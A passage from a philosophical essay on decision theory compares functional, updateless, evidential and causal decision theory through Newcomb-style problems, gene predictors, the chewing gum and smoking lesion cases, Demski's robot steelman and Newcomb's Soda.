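This shows that a flip in the advice is not a fault in itself. But in the example the values change smoothly, with one-boxing $100 worse than two-boxing at 0.0009 and $100 better at 0.0011. Suppose instead that an agent knows exactly how her perfect predictor works, and that computing the same function is all or nothing. The advantage of one-boxing then jumps from −$1,000 on one side of the line to $999,000 on the other, though the two cases are almost physically identical. This jump is the real problem that MacAskill's objection exposes. You can avoid it by letting sameness of function come in degrees, for instance by asking how likely it is that a change in your reasoning would have changed the forecast. An agent who isn't sure where the line falls also avoids it, because she averages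 over the places where it might be.

### Whether anything settles which function a process runs

Allowing for degrees doesn't help if, as MacAskill thinks, there is no fact about which function a process runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't, and vice versa. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, which you can interpret either way. If he is right, a predictor's simulation of you is also open to different interpretations, and FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation of its outputs and two-boxing on another.

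Allowing every possible reading causes a different problem, because one system can then run a great many algorithms at once. Most accounts of physical computation match a system's states to an algorithm's steps, and there may be many ways to do this. If part of the US economy happened to match your decision procedure, you would have to consider how the economy would differ if you took both boxes.

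Demski called this a big challenge. He suggested that logical dependence could be partly subjective, as probabilities are for many statisticians, though he granted that a theory gets worse the more it leaves subjective. He also thinks that for other purposes, such as judging whether an organism is suffering, we need facts about which computation is running. That is a reason to look for an account of those facts, but it doesn't tell us how to determine them.

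Wolfgang Schwarz raised a related problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which includes parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Even if everyone agreed on which processes run your function, you would still have to suppose that it gives an output it doesn't give. That is mathematically impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one-boxing. If it had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but by the same logic it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities would go wrong too, because she would still be certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something it rules out.

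Demski answers that CDT ultimately has the same difficulty, because physics is mathematical and an agent's physical acts follow from it. Schwarz had already rejected a similar claim by Yudkowsky and Soares. When Schwarz asks what would happen if you one-boxed, he imagines your decision function outputting one-boxing and sees nothing impossible in that.

FDT may recommend one act in your problem and a different act in a slightly different problem. Schwarz also asks whether you can hold the second recommendation fixed when you suppose that the first had been different. If you can't, FDT may sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. Anyone who draws a line between studies and simulations has to answer this question for almost all the participants in a study, because they seldom faced exactly your problem.

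He also described a case in which someone before you used your decision procedure. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you might never have existed, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child, even though you will exist whatever you decide. Your father has the same role as a study participant whose choice has already settled your payoff. Someone who would one-box because of such participants has to either accept that she should also have the child or explain why not.

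Schwarz suggested a way to avoid the impossible mathematics. You could suppose that you are the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem, since such agents could exist even if you aren't one. A predictor that scanned and simulated you would then have got a different result, but the participants in an earlier study would still have chosen as they did. Drawing the line this way includes simulations of you and excludes all studies, even those whose participants reason just as you do. It also excludes the psychological twin in the prisoner's dilemma, whom Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to include.

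### The exchange of summer 2026

On 29 June 2026, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog took up these objections in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Suppose your brother reasons somewhat as you do, and you want to know whether his procedure would have given a different output if yours had. An obvious method is to ask what you would expect him to do if you learned your own procedure's output, but this method also recommends one-boxing against a predictor that reads genes, because learning that your procedure one-boxes is evidence that you lack the two-boxing gene.

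You could restrict the method to other algorithms, which would exclude genes. The essay's counterexample is a variant of the smoking lesion in which an algorithm checks for the lesion, damages the health of anyone who has it, and makes them more likely to smoke. Your own output is then evidence about that algorithm's output, so the method again recommends giving up smoking. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between procedures that doesn't depend on how often their outputs match or on irrelevant resemblances, such as making similar jokes. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such a measure exists. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends FDT's answers against the essay but sets this objection aside, because its author doesn't know enough about the research on logical counterfactuals.

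A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay showed how an agent could sometimes prove what she needs. A program in a red room plays a prisoner's dilemma against its twin in a blue room. The twin is written in a programming language that is the same as the program's own except that capital and small letters are swapped. The program assumes that it will cooperate and considers the steps that would lead to that choice. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout leaves every step valid, and translating between the two languages never changes what a program does. So if the program cooperates, its twin does too, and the same argument works for defecting.

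This is a good reply to the puzzle about calculators because the program doesn't have to determine which language is right. But it requires an exact translation, and nobody has one for two human beings.

A proposal called pragmatic FDT, which appeared on 3 July 2026, is meant to work without proofs. It leaves open what makes two algorithms the same and asks whether anyone can construct a map between them. If *f* is your procedure and *g* is some other process, you need a relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

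g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the inputs that matter. MacAskill's calculators pass easily, because φ only has to add or remove a minus sign. The map may also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might react alike to a very low offer and have nothing else in common.

A pragmatic functional agent starts with the act that CDT recommends and its expected value. She then looks for maps that are probably correct. For each map, she finds the best choice assuming the map is correct, and weights the value of that choice by the probability that it is. If the weighted value is higher than that of CDT's act, she acts on the map. Otherwise she follows CDT. She can ignore the US economy because nobody has found a match between it and her brain that she could use.

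She looks for maps much as a programmer would. She can compare the code of two processes, or give both a wide range of inputs and try to find one on which they differ. If a predictor claims a great record, she can run randomised trials to see whether it is following her decision process or only a gene that goes with it. The two-boxing gene fails this standard even with a correlation of 99.9 percent, because she would have to see the gene change with her decision. Nationality fails too, so a Scot can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. (An English player could try a Scottish accent, but this works only if the predictor is dim enough to go by accents.)

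Pragmatic FDT's recommendation changes with the type of predictor, in the way that bothered MacAskill. It recommends two-boxing against a predictor that goes by nationality, and usually against a shrewd judge of character, but one-boxing against a full simulator. The recommendation changes again if the player becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, in which case she should one-box there and two-box in reality.

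The comparison with the causal baseline seems to need fixing. Suppose a player knows that she follows pragmatic FDT and expects to one-box against a good simulator, so she is almost certain that the opaque box is full. By CDT's calculation, two-boxing is worth about $1,001,000 to her, and one-boxing can't be worth more than $1,000,000, so the map doesn't beat the baseline and she takes both boxes. But if she expects to take both, she should expect the opaque box to be empty, and the map looks worth using again. She would stop switching between the two choices if she also evaluated two-boxing on the assumption that the map holds, which makes it worth only $1,000.

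### Adding a simulation that changes nothing

If a predictor already matches your choice perfectly, adding a simulation can't improve the match. *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), by Johannes Treutlein, uses this to test logical decision theories. In his Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega tells you that it created you and flipped a coin on the day you were born. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made you so that you would one-box in this problem. If tails, it left the box empty and made you so that you would two-box. You don't know how it fixed your choice. It may have given you a particular decision theory or added one hard-coded rule to your brain.

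Treutlein thinks you should one-box, as EDT recommends, because you will then discover that the coin landed heads. CDT and TDT recommend two-boxing, since the coin toss is not an effect of your choice and doesn't run your procedure. He was less sure about UDT but thought it would probably recommend two-boxing too.

In the second version, Omega creates you the same way, then simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The coin still determines what you do, so every player gets the same money as before. Yet UDT would now probably recommend one-boxing, because the contents of the box depend on a run of your procedure. Treutlein found it confusing that the best choice should change even though the correlation and the payoffs stay the same.

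One commenter, who had worked on UDT for years, thought it would recommend one-boxing in the first version too. You can prove from the problem description that the box is full if you one-box, and UDT requires nothing more. This holds if you care only about your own winnings. If you care equally about the person Omega would have created had the coin landed the other way, you should be indifferent, because one of you will one-box and the other will two-box either way.

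Another commenter reasoned that an agent who two-boxes can't exist in a world where the coin landed heads, because Omega would have put somebody else there. On this view, your choice determines which of the two worlds you inhabit. Treutlein replied that a version of UDT with this feature might be equivalent to an updateless form of EDT. The oddity would then disappear, but so would the line between studies and simulations, because if you can choose which world you inhabit when a coin fixes your choice, you can presumably also do so when a gene fixes it.

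A critic in the same discussion imagined three gurus who teach CDT, EDT and logical decision theory to orphans. Omega creates six children, three on heads and three on tails, and gives each guru one heads child and one tails child. All the heads children one-box and get $1,000,000, and all the tails children two-box and get $1,000. Each guru's pupils average $500,500, so the EDT pupils gain nothing from learning EDT. The tails child who learned EDT tries to take one box but somehow takes both. The critic concluded that the problem separates what the children do from what they intend, and that EDT deserves no credit for the winners' success.

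Treutlein answered that Omega could have acted by shaping the children's opinions, so that a tails child would never find EDT convincing. This removes the conflict between intention and act, but it means the coin also determines which arguments a child accepts, and the gurus' teaching still doesn't affect what anyone earns.

According to a rebuttal posted on 30 March 2022, neither version is a proper decision problem. In Newcomb's problem, you can ask which procedure you would like to be running, and the answer is one that one-boxes, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice. In the Coin Flip Creation, this question makes no sense because the coin picks your procedure. An agent who follows FDT exists unaltered only if the coin lands tails, and in that case she gets $1,000 by two-boxing instead of nothing. On the rebuttal's account, she isn't to blame for missing the million, because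 she lost it in a coin toss before she existed.

This seems right as long as the coin completely determines the choice. But Treutlein said that his argument for one-boxing also works if the correlation is high but not perfect, and in that case the added simulation does make a difference. Suppose Omega creates 1,000 players, half of them on heads, and 10 percent of each half act against their design.

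| Coin and choice | Players | Box when the coin decides | Box when an accurate simulation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, one-box | 450 | Full | Full |
| Heads, two-box | 50 | Full | Empty |
| Tails, one-box | 50 | Empty | Full |
| Tails, two-box | 450 | Empty | Empty |

When the coin determines what is in the box, 90 percent of one-boxers and 10 percent of two-boxers find it full, compared with all one-boxers and no two-boxers when the simulation determines it. The 100 players who acted against their design account for the whole difference. If a theory's advice differs between the two cases, that reflects a real change in the correlation, at least for players who might be among those 100.

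To keep the correlation the same, the simulation would have to be wrong about exactly those 100 players. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* constructs such a case. One predictor checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9 percent of the time. Another runs a simulation that is 99.9 percent accurate and is wrong about exactly the people whose gene doesn't match their choice. The two predictors always agree, but Bentham's Bulldog claimed that FDT recommends two-boxing against the first and one-boxing against the second. This seemed absurd to him because, if both predictors sent in their forecasts and the first to arrive determined the contents of the box, it surely wouldn't matter which one was faster.

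Two commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay, which no longer contains the example, replied that FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. One explained that if the simulation is wrong whenever a player departs from her gene, FDT's recommendation has no effect on what the simulated player does. This reply works if the two predictors would agree whatever a player did. If they have only happened to agree about everyone so far, the simulation might still correctly predict a player whom the gene test gets wrong, and an agent who follows FDT would want to know which forecast arrives first. A few players who choose by counting the letters in a name would probably be enough to tell the two predictors apart.

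## How to trace whether the study set the outcome or only reported it

Oesterheld's problem doesn't specify why the predictor checks your DNA for the two-boxing gene rather than another gene. Wei Dai argued in a 2015 comment on Oesterheld's post that the right choice under his updateless decision theory (UDT) depends on the reason. Under UDT, you should one-box if the predictor looked for a gene that goes with two-boxing, but take both boxes if it picked a gene for some unrelated reason and the link with two-boxing is a coincidence.

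The argument applies a method from *Towards a New Decision Theory*. To compare two outputs of your procedure, you find every process that uses the output and trace the difference through its later effects. You can ignore anything that is the same under both outputs. If some of a study's participants run your procedure, a different output changes what they chose, and may change what the study found. You then have to check whether the difference affects the money.

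### A predictor that searches for the gene

Dai compared two ways the world might be. In the first, agents who follow UDT one-box in this problem, so the only genes correlated with two-boxing are those that compel people to take both boxes or give them a decision procedure with no logical connection to UDT. In the second, UDT agents two-box, so any gene that leads people to follow UDT is also correlated with two-boxing. Only one of these is logically possible, because UDT has only one output in this problem. The agent doesn't yet know which, and she settles it by working out what to do.

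In an invented population of 1,000 players, 300 run your procedure, and all 300 carry a gene *g* that nobody else has. Another 200 carry a gene *c* that compels them to two-box. The other 500 carry neither gene and one-box. Before filling the boxes, the predictor studied an earlier group with the same make-up, in which the carriers of *g* ran your procedure on an input that was the same in the relevant respects, as FDT requires. The predictor looked for the most common gene associated with two-boxing and filled the box of every player who lacks that gene.

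| | Your procedure two-boxes | Your procedure one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene the predictor reads | g | c |
| Full boxes | 700 | 800 |
| Each of your 300 gets | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each of the 200 with *c* gets | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Each of the other 500 gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If your procedure two-boxes, both genes are correlated with two-boxing in the study, and *g* is the more common of the two. If it one-boxes, only *c* is correlated with two-boxing. You carry *g* in either case. Your procedure's output can't change your DNA, but it does change which gene the predictor uses.

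One-boxing loses the carriers of *c* $1,000,000 each, but the 300 people who run your procedure gain $999,000 each, so the whole population is $99.7 million better off. Under this rule, one-boxing can never reduce the number of full boxes, because it makes a difference only when *g* is more common than *c*, and the predictor then leaves fewer boxes empty by reading *c*.

If *c* had 350 carriers, the predictor would read *c* whatever your procedure did, and you could take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. If you don't know which gene is more common, you should one-box if the probability that it is *g* exceeds 0.001, the usual threshold for these payoffs.

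Treutlein restated Dai's point in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, writing that agents who follow UDT could commit to one-boxing and so ensure that their genes always correlate with one-boxing. In a sense, those genes would then indirectly "simulate" UDT, because a predictor that read them would be relying on what UDT recommends. But this requires most carriers of the genes to follow UDT. Suppose that only some of the 300 carriers of *g* run your procedure, and that the rest two-box whatever it outputs. Among the 700 people without *g*, 200 two-box, or about 28.6 percent, so *g* still correlates with two-boxing if more than 28.6 percent of its carriers two-box, even if your procedure one-boxes. At least 215 of the 300 must therefore run your procedure before its output can make the predictor switch to *c*. If only 214 do, the other 86 are enough to keep *g* correlated with two-boxing, so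 your box is empty either way and you should take both.

### A predictor that draws a gene at random

Dai's other version was meant to match the medical cases, where nobody looks for a gene correlated with chewing gum so that they can give its carriers abscesses. In each possible world, the predictor draws one gene at random from a list of all human genes and fills the box of everyone who lacks it. You happen to live in a world where the gene it drew is correlated with two-boxing.

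| Gene the predictor draws | Full boxes if your procedure two-boxes | Full boxes if your procedure one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| g | 700 | 700 |
| c | 800 | 800 |
| A gene for eye colour that 100 people carry | 900 | 900 |

The draw determines how many boxes are full and who gets them, whatever your procedure. Two-boxing therefore gives each of your 300 people an extra $1,000 and costs nobody anything.

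Oesterheld at first thought that one-boxing should still win. If UDT agents two-box, they probably have the two-boxing gene and miss the million, and if they one-box, they probably don't have it. A calculation seems to support him. Suppose *g* and *c* are the only genes on the list that ever go with two-boxing, and you hear that the predictor drew a gene that does. If your procedure two-boxes, the gene is equally likely to be *g* or *c*, so on average you get

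0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000

If your procedure one-boxes, only *c* goes with two-boxing, so the predictor must have drawn *c*, and you get $1,000,000. An evidential agent who reasons this way takes one box.

A UDT agent doesn't revise its probabilities on hearing the news, so it still counts the worlds where the predictor drew *g*. In those worlds, your 300 find their boxes empty whatever your procedure outputs. If your procedure one-boxes, *g* is no longer a two-boxing gene, so they don't hear that the predictor drew one. One-boxing therefore guarantees that people who run your procedure and hear about a two-boxing gene have full boxes, but it does this by changing who hears the news, without filling any boxes. An evidential agent who had to choose a policy before the draw would commit to taking both boxes for the same reason.

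Oesterheld came to accept that the number of full boxes stays the same. He then asked whether the random version was a Newcomb problem, since the predictor mostly looks at genes that have nothing to do with boxes. The objection to the example is reasonable, but Dai's conclusion doesn't depend on the random draw.

### Whether the result of the study affects the money

Suppose the predictor always reads *g* and fills the boxes of people who lack it. It settled on *g* long ago, for reasons unrelated to anyone's choice of boxes. Researchers later study the 1,000 players and publish their findings.

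| | Your procedure two-boxes | Your procedure one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers of *g* who two-box | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Others who two-box | 200 of 700 | 200 of 700 |
| What the study finds about *g* | It goes with two-boxing | It goes with one-boxing |
| Full boxes | 700 | 700 |
| Each of your 300 gets | $1,000 | $0 |

Your procedure determines what every carrier of *g* does, so changing its output can reverse the study's finding. But that change can't cause any more boxes to be filled, because the predictor never looked at the study.

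Dai's argument implies a general distinction, though he didn't put it in these terms. Either somebody used the study's results to decide the payoffs, or the study only reported a correlation produced by something that would have given the same payoffs without it. Even complete logical influence over the participants' choices changes your payoff only if somebody used the results to set it. Showing that the participants ran your procedure is therefore not enough to justify one-boxing.

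To tell the two kinds of study apart, you can imagine that a fire destroyed the records before anyone read them. The predictor that searches for a gene would have had no records to search, so it would have had to fill the boxes some other way. The predictor that always reads *g* would have filled the boxes the same way, and the players would only have known less about why some of them were rich.

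Some cases exclude the first possibility by design. In Newcomb's Soda, from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, you drink one of two sodas in a double-blind trial. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. You then choose one of these ice creams. You get $1,000 if you choose vanilla, and $1,000,000 if you drank the soda that causes the desire for chocolate, whichever ice cream you choose. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong essay by pallas, supposes that each soda is equally likely and that 90 percent of people choose the flavour their soda makes them want. An evidential agent then expects the same payoffs as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, so the essay recommends chocolate.

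The essay argues that an approach should be judged by who ends up rich, and people who choose chocolate are richer on average. But in a trial of 1,000 people, about 500 drink the chocolate soda, and the allocation doesn't depend on what any of them will choose. If everyone's procedure switched from vanilla to chocolate, the trial would produce no more millionaires, and each person who switched would be $1,000 poorer. The 90 percent figure would also disappear, because everyone would eat chocolate, whichever soda they drank.

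A commenter on the essay made a similar point with two preschools. Suppose researchers observe the children in both buildings one day, and nearly all the children they see in the first building grow up to be richer than those in the second. You could take your daughter to the first building at the right time of day and then go home. She would have the trait that predicted wealth, but you would have no reason to expect her to become rich. The trip might be worthwhile if a donor planned to give money to every child on the researchers' list.

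Oesterheld's original story doesn't say whether the predictor used the study. The 0.001 threshold applies here too, to the probability that the predictor used it and that your procedure's output decides which gene the predictor reads. An agent who follows a logical decision theory would have to be very sure of the predictor's history to take both boxes. In the chewing gum case, the corresponding probability is practically zero, because no study of gum chewers plays a part in causing abscesses.

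Dai thought this explained why people want to one-box in Oesterheld's problem but would chew the gum. In Dai's view, readers of the gene story assume, without being told, that the predictor went looking for a two-boxing gene. Oesterheld had suspected an unstated intuition in the medical story, but Dai placed the unstated assumption in the story about boxes. Nobody seems to have asked readers what they assume. Some may instead carry over their answer from the ordinary Newcomb problem, or follow EDT without noticing. Those readers would still one-box after hearing that the predictor always reads *g*.

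### Oesterheld's reply that the gene is always read

Oesterheld couldn't see the difference between the two cases. In the chewing gum problem, the body's cells always read the gene CGTA and copy it into RNA, which leads to throat abscesses. They also read the rest of the DNA, but that only affects traits like nose size. In the gene problem, the predictor always reads the two-boxing gene and uses it to set the payout. It may also look at the rest of your DNA, but it ignores what it finds there.

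Whether this answers Dai depends on what "the two-boxing gene" refers to. It could name a particular stretch of DNA, as "CGTA" does. The predictor would then read that stretch even if its carriers had all one-boxed, and Oesterheld would be right that the two cases have the same structure. UDT should then treat them alike, chewing the gum and taking both boxes.

The phrase "two-boxing gene" could also mean whichever gene turns out to go with two-boxing. The predictor still reads a two-boxing gene every time, but which gene that is depends on what people choose. In the population of 1,000, it is *g* if your procedure two-boxes and *c* if it one-boxes. This doesn't happen with CGTA, because cells don't select it based on whether its carriers chew gum. Its carriers would still get abscesses if they all stopped chewing.

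Oesterheld's own clarification supports the description. When Dai proposed that the predictor might look at the most common gene correlated with two-boxing, Oesterheld said this was more or less what he had meant, and perhaps the more realistic version. On that reading, the study does lie on the path and his reply fails. He was right, though, that his causal graph doesn't show this. The graph starts with a gene already singled out, with arrows to the choice and to the box. Showing Dai's point would require another arrow into the predictor, from the study that identified which gene to read.

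### Whether abstaining could change who carries the gene

Oesterheld's second reply was that by not chewing gum, you could change whether other UDT agents chew it, and so whether UDT agents' genes include CGTA. He allowed an exception if you know that CGTA has no effect on how you finally resolve the problem, but the story doesn't state this, and if it did, EDT would recommend chewing as well.

The first part of this reply seems to confuse changing which choice a gene goes with and changing who has the gene. In the population of 1,000, one-boxing changes whether *g* goes with one-boxing or two-boxing, but the same 300 people carry *g*. Likewise, if all UDT agents gave up gum, whatever genes they have would go with abstaining, but any who had CGTA would still have it and would still get abscesses.

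*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* and its commenters describe a stranger world in which a choice could affect who carries a gene. You must press button A or button B. People with one gene live to 100, and people with another die of cancer at about 40. A perfect predictor tells you that everyone who presses A has the first gene and everyone who presses B has the second. The essay advises pressing A and concludes that you can, in a sense, choose your genes.

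One commenter asked how the match between buttons and genes could come about, and found three ways:

- The predictor might offer the game only to people whose choice will match their genes. Pressing A is then a free genetic test, but does nothing for people with the cancer gene, who don't get to play if they would press A.
- It might interfere with people's choices. If you have the cancer gene, you will find yourself pressing B whatever you resolved to do.
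- It might alter people's genes to match the choice it expects.

Committing to A helps your health only if a forecast of your choice determines which gene you have. A commenter described such a case, in which the predictor forecasts your choice, perhaps before you are born, and edits your DNA accordingly. Your decision procedure's output then affects the forecast, the forecast affects the gene, and the gene affects how long you live. Oesterheld's reply would be correct if people got CGTA this way. But people inherit CGTA from their parents, and nothing in the chewing gum story makes inheritance depend on a forecast about gum.

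The exception Oesterheld allowed raises a harder problem, because if CGTA does affect how people resolve the decision problem, it may have helped shape the procedure an agent is now running. AlephNeil (2010) considered this possibility for the smoking lesion in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* If the lesion makes people smoke without changing what they want, it must have determined part of their source code before they had any say in it. According to AlephNeil, a UDT agent tries to "wipe the slate clean" and work out what the whole code should be. It therefore discards the correlation between the lesion and the choice, treats the lesion as a matter of chance, and smokes.

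Treutlein objected in *Did EDT get it right all along?* that an agent can't step outside physics to do this. If she rewrites her code, something physical caused her to rewrite it, and her success can correlate with events that aren't copies of her procedure. This is a good objection to discarding the correlation, since an agent who manages to abstain may well have learned something about whether she has the lesion. But her procedure's output still can't affect the lesion, so the objection gives an evidential agent, but not a UDT agent, a reason to abstain.

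Treutlein also suggested that UDT might reason differently, because by not smoking it might become more likely to exist in a world where the UDT agent lacks the gene. Otherwise, he reasoned, no study could find a correlation between UDT agents' genes and their smoking. He is right that such a correlation couldn't arise if the agents all ran the same procedure on the same input, since they would all make the same choice. A correlation among UDT agents would show that the gene had changed the procedure in some of them or overridden it, but not that anyone's choice had affected who had the gene. If 300 people inherit the gene and 700 don't, 300 people have it whatever either group's procedure outputs.

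Oesterheld's exception is correct, and Treutlein made nearly the same point about participants who used another decision theory or had not heard of the correlation. EDT and UDT differ only when the gene influences what informed agents decide after deliberating and the agent can't detect that influence. Her choice is then evidence about her genes, and under EDT she should take it into account. Under UDT she should ignore it unless somebody used a study of people like her to decide who would fall ill.

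## How to apply the steps to the smoking lesion and other medical cases

To judge a medical study, you need to know what the researchers measured, what their subjects knew, whether those subjects decided as you do, and whether the results affected who fell ill. Chewing gum, the smoking lesion and Newcomb's Soda have the same causal graph, but the answers to these questions differ between them.

### Chewing gum

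Yudkowsky presents the gum problem in two stages. A first study finds that 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 percent of people who don't. Anyone who knew only this result would give up gum. A second study finds that most chewers carry the gene CGTA, and it reports death rates separately for carriers and non-carriers.

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
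|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum lowers the risk in both rows. A test-tube experiment showed that saliva from chewing gum can kill the bacteria that form the abscesses, which may explain the lower risk. The researchers guess that natural selection gave carriers a tendency to chew because they most need the protection. Yudkowsky preferred gum to the more familiar example of cigarettes because cigarettes really do cause cancer, and readers often let what they know about the world override the premises of a puzzle.

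For CDT, let *p* be the probability that you carry the gene. Your risk of death is

Chew: 0.89p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.81p

Don't chew: 0.99p + 0.11(1 − p) = 0.11 + 0.88p

Chewing cuts the risk by 0.03 + 0.07p, which is somewhere between 3 and 10 percentage points, so a causal agent chews.

EDT needs the share of chewers who carry the gene and the share of abstainers who do, and Yudkowsky gives neither. They can't be recovered from the first study, because its figures don't quite fit the table. The death rate among chewers has to lie between 8 and 89 percent, so it can't be 90, and the rate among abstainers can't be below 11. Suppose instead that 90 percent of chewers and 10 percent of abstainers are carriers. Then

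Chew: 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

Don't chew: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

An evidential agent who applies these shares to herself gives up gum, because chewing would be evidence that her risk of death is 81 percent, while abstaining would be evidence that it is 20 percent.

An evidential agent needs a much stronger correlation to abstain from gum than to take one box. If half the population carries CGTA and half chews gum, abstaining looks better only when the share of carriers is at least 7.7 percentage points higher among chewers than among abstainers. With $1,000,000 in the opaque box, a gap of a tenth of a point was enough to favor taking one box. An agent who expects a gap of half a point, like the earlier reader of the small sample of deliberators, should therefore take one box in the gene problem and still chew gum. The size of the prize alone may explain part of the contrast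 that puzzled Oesterheld.

The subjects of the first study presumably chewed or abstained without having heard of CGTA. If the evolutionary explanation is right, the tendency is also older than any study and affects people who know nothing about genes. In *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, the evidential answer depends on what the subjects knew, as it did in the gene study. You should chew if the subjects knew nothing, and abstain if they knew what you know and their choices still followed the gene. The essay also allows for cases in between, where family stories about gum and bad throats had led some subjects to suspect the link.

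On the most natural reading of Yudkowsky's story, EDT and CDT both recommend chewing gum. Their recommendations differ only if the story includes a second population whose members have read the research and whose choices still correlate with the gene.

### A lesion that works through enjoyment

*Smoking Lesion* states the standard version of the smoking problem, in which a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. You would prefer to smoke whether or not you will get cancer. The statement leaves out how the lesion leads people to smoke.

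*The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* supposes that the lesion makes people enjoy smoking. The lesion is then more common in smokers than in non-smokers overall, but among people who enjoy smoking, it is equally common in both groups.

If you know that you enjoy cigarettes, you already have evidence that you have the lesion, and giving them up won't change that evidence. This is the simplest form of the tickle defence. Someone who has never smoked doesn't yet know whether she would enjoy it, and she may get the same bad news from her first cigarette. But her decision to try it isn't evidence of the lesion, because a lesion that acts only through enjoyment can't have influenced her before she has smoked.

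*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* objects that this changes the problem, because a gene that makes you feel an urge to do something is different from a gene that makes you choose it. The distinction is real, but a gene has to influence a choice by some route, and the obvious route to smoking is a liking for cigarettes. A reader who wants to use the lesion as an objection to EDT has to describe a different route.

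### A lesion that works through values you can't observe

Abram Demski tried to describe one in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a steelman is the strongest version of an argument). He agreed that the classic lesion problem is badly posed for evidential agents, since none of them would smoke. His replacement preserves a correlation even in a population of only evidential agents.

A factory has built equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots can't see the list.

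| | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, destroyed | −90 | −100 |
| Smoke-lover, spared | +10 | 0 |
| Other robot, destroyed | −101 | −100 |
| Other robot, spared | −1 | 0 |

The robots also don't know which kind they are. Each has a belief module and a decision module. The decision module uses the robot's values to score its options, but the belief module has no access to those values or the scoring. A robot can infer what it wants only from what it does, so it has no tickle to notice.

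Demski supposes that every robot occasionally tries an action at random. If smoke-lovers smoked only on those occasions, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would have every reason to smoke. If they all smoked regularly, smoking would mean almost certain destruction, and they would stop. They settle at a rate in between. Say the other robots smoke by accident once in 1,000 choices. The smoke-lovers then smoke about 1.5 times in 1,000, so they make up 60 percent of smokers but only about 50 percent of abstainers, and a smoke-lover calculates

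Smoke: 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50

Don't smoke: −0.5 × 100 = −50

It is indifferent, which keeps the rate steady. A commenter worked out the general rule and checked it with a short computer simulation. When a share *n* of the robots are smoke-lovers, and *n* is below 0.9, the smoke-lovers smoke 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) times as often as the other robots.

The result looks bad for EDT. Smoke-lovers that follow EDT almost never smoke, so each loses 10 units of pleasure, and the hunter destroys them anyway. A smoke-lover that follows CDT always smokes. Demski added that choosing a policy in advance doesn't solve this problem for EDT, because the robots already know so little about themselves that they wouldn't know any less if they chose earlier.

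One commenter replied that the robots' arithmetic is inconsistent. A smoke-lover gives some probability to being the other kind of robot, but it scores that possibility with a smoke-lover's values. If it scored each possibility with the values that go with it, both kinds of robot would do the same calculation and act alike, so smoking would carry no information. With equal numbers of each kind,

Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5

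Don't smoke: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

and every robot smokes, with no need for CDT.

The same commenter used the robots' ignorance of their own kind to argue against CDT. In a modified version, a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, but loses 90 if it survives and suffers the after-effects. The other robots lose 100 by smoking in any case, and not smoking is worth 0 to every robot. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so it expects to be destroyed and smokes for a gain of 10. A causal smoke-lover gives itself an even chance of being either kind, values smoking at −40, and doesn't smoke. Another commenter defended CDT with the example of a magic sword that blesses good people and torments evil ones. If you can't tell which you are and half of your neighbours are evil, leaving the sword alone seems sensible. A person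 might notice a warm feeling at the thought of holding it and take that as evidence of being good, but the puzzle doesn't supply that information.

Demski called the first example excellent. He sketched a rule that smokes in both cases by comparing each act with its alternative while keeping whatever the act reveals about the robot's type, though he admitted that the rule was contrived. He had also conceded from the start that the robots are badly designed. They do show that EDT can go wrong for an agent who can't condition on something that drives her own choice, and people are often in that position. An important difference from the gum chewers is that the robots all know about the correlation, and the smoke-lovers all run the same procedure with the same values. However, there is no path from their choices to the hunter's list.

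### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky designed his soda trial as the reverse of Newcomb's problem. Subjects receive $1,000,000 if they drank the chocolate soda and $1,000 if they eat vanilla ice cream. The trial is double-blind, and a pseudo-random algorithm assigns each soda to half of the subjects. You learn which flavour your soda made you want only by seeing which ice cream you pick. Among earlier subjects, 90 percent of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90 percent of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

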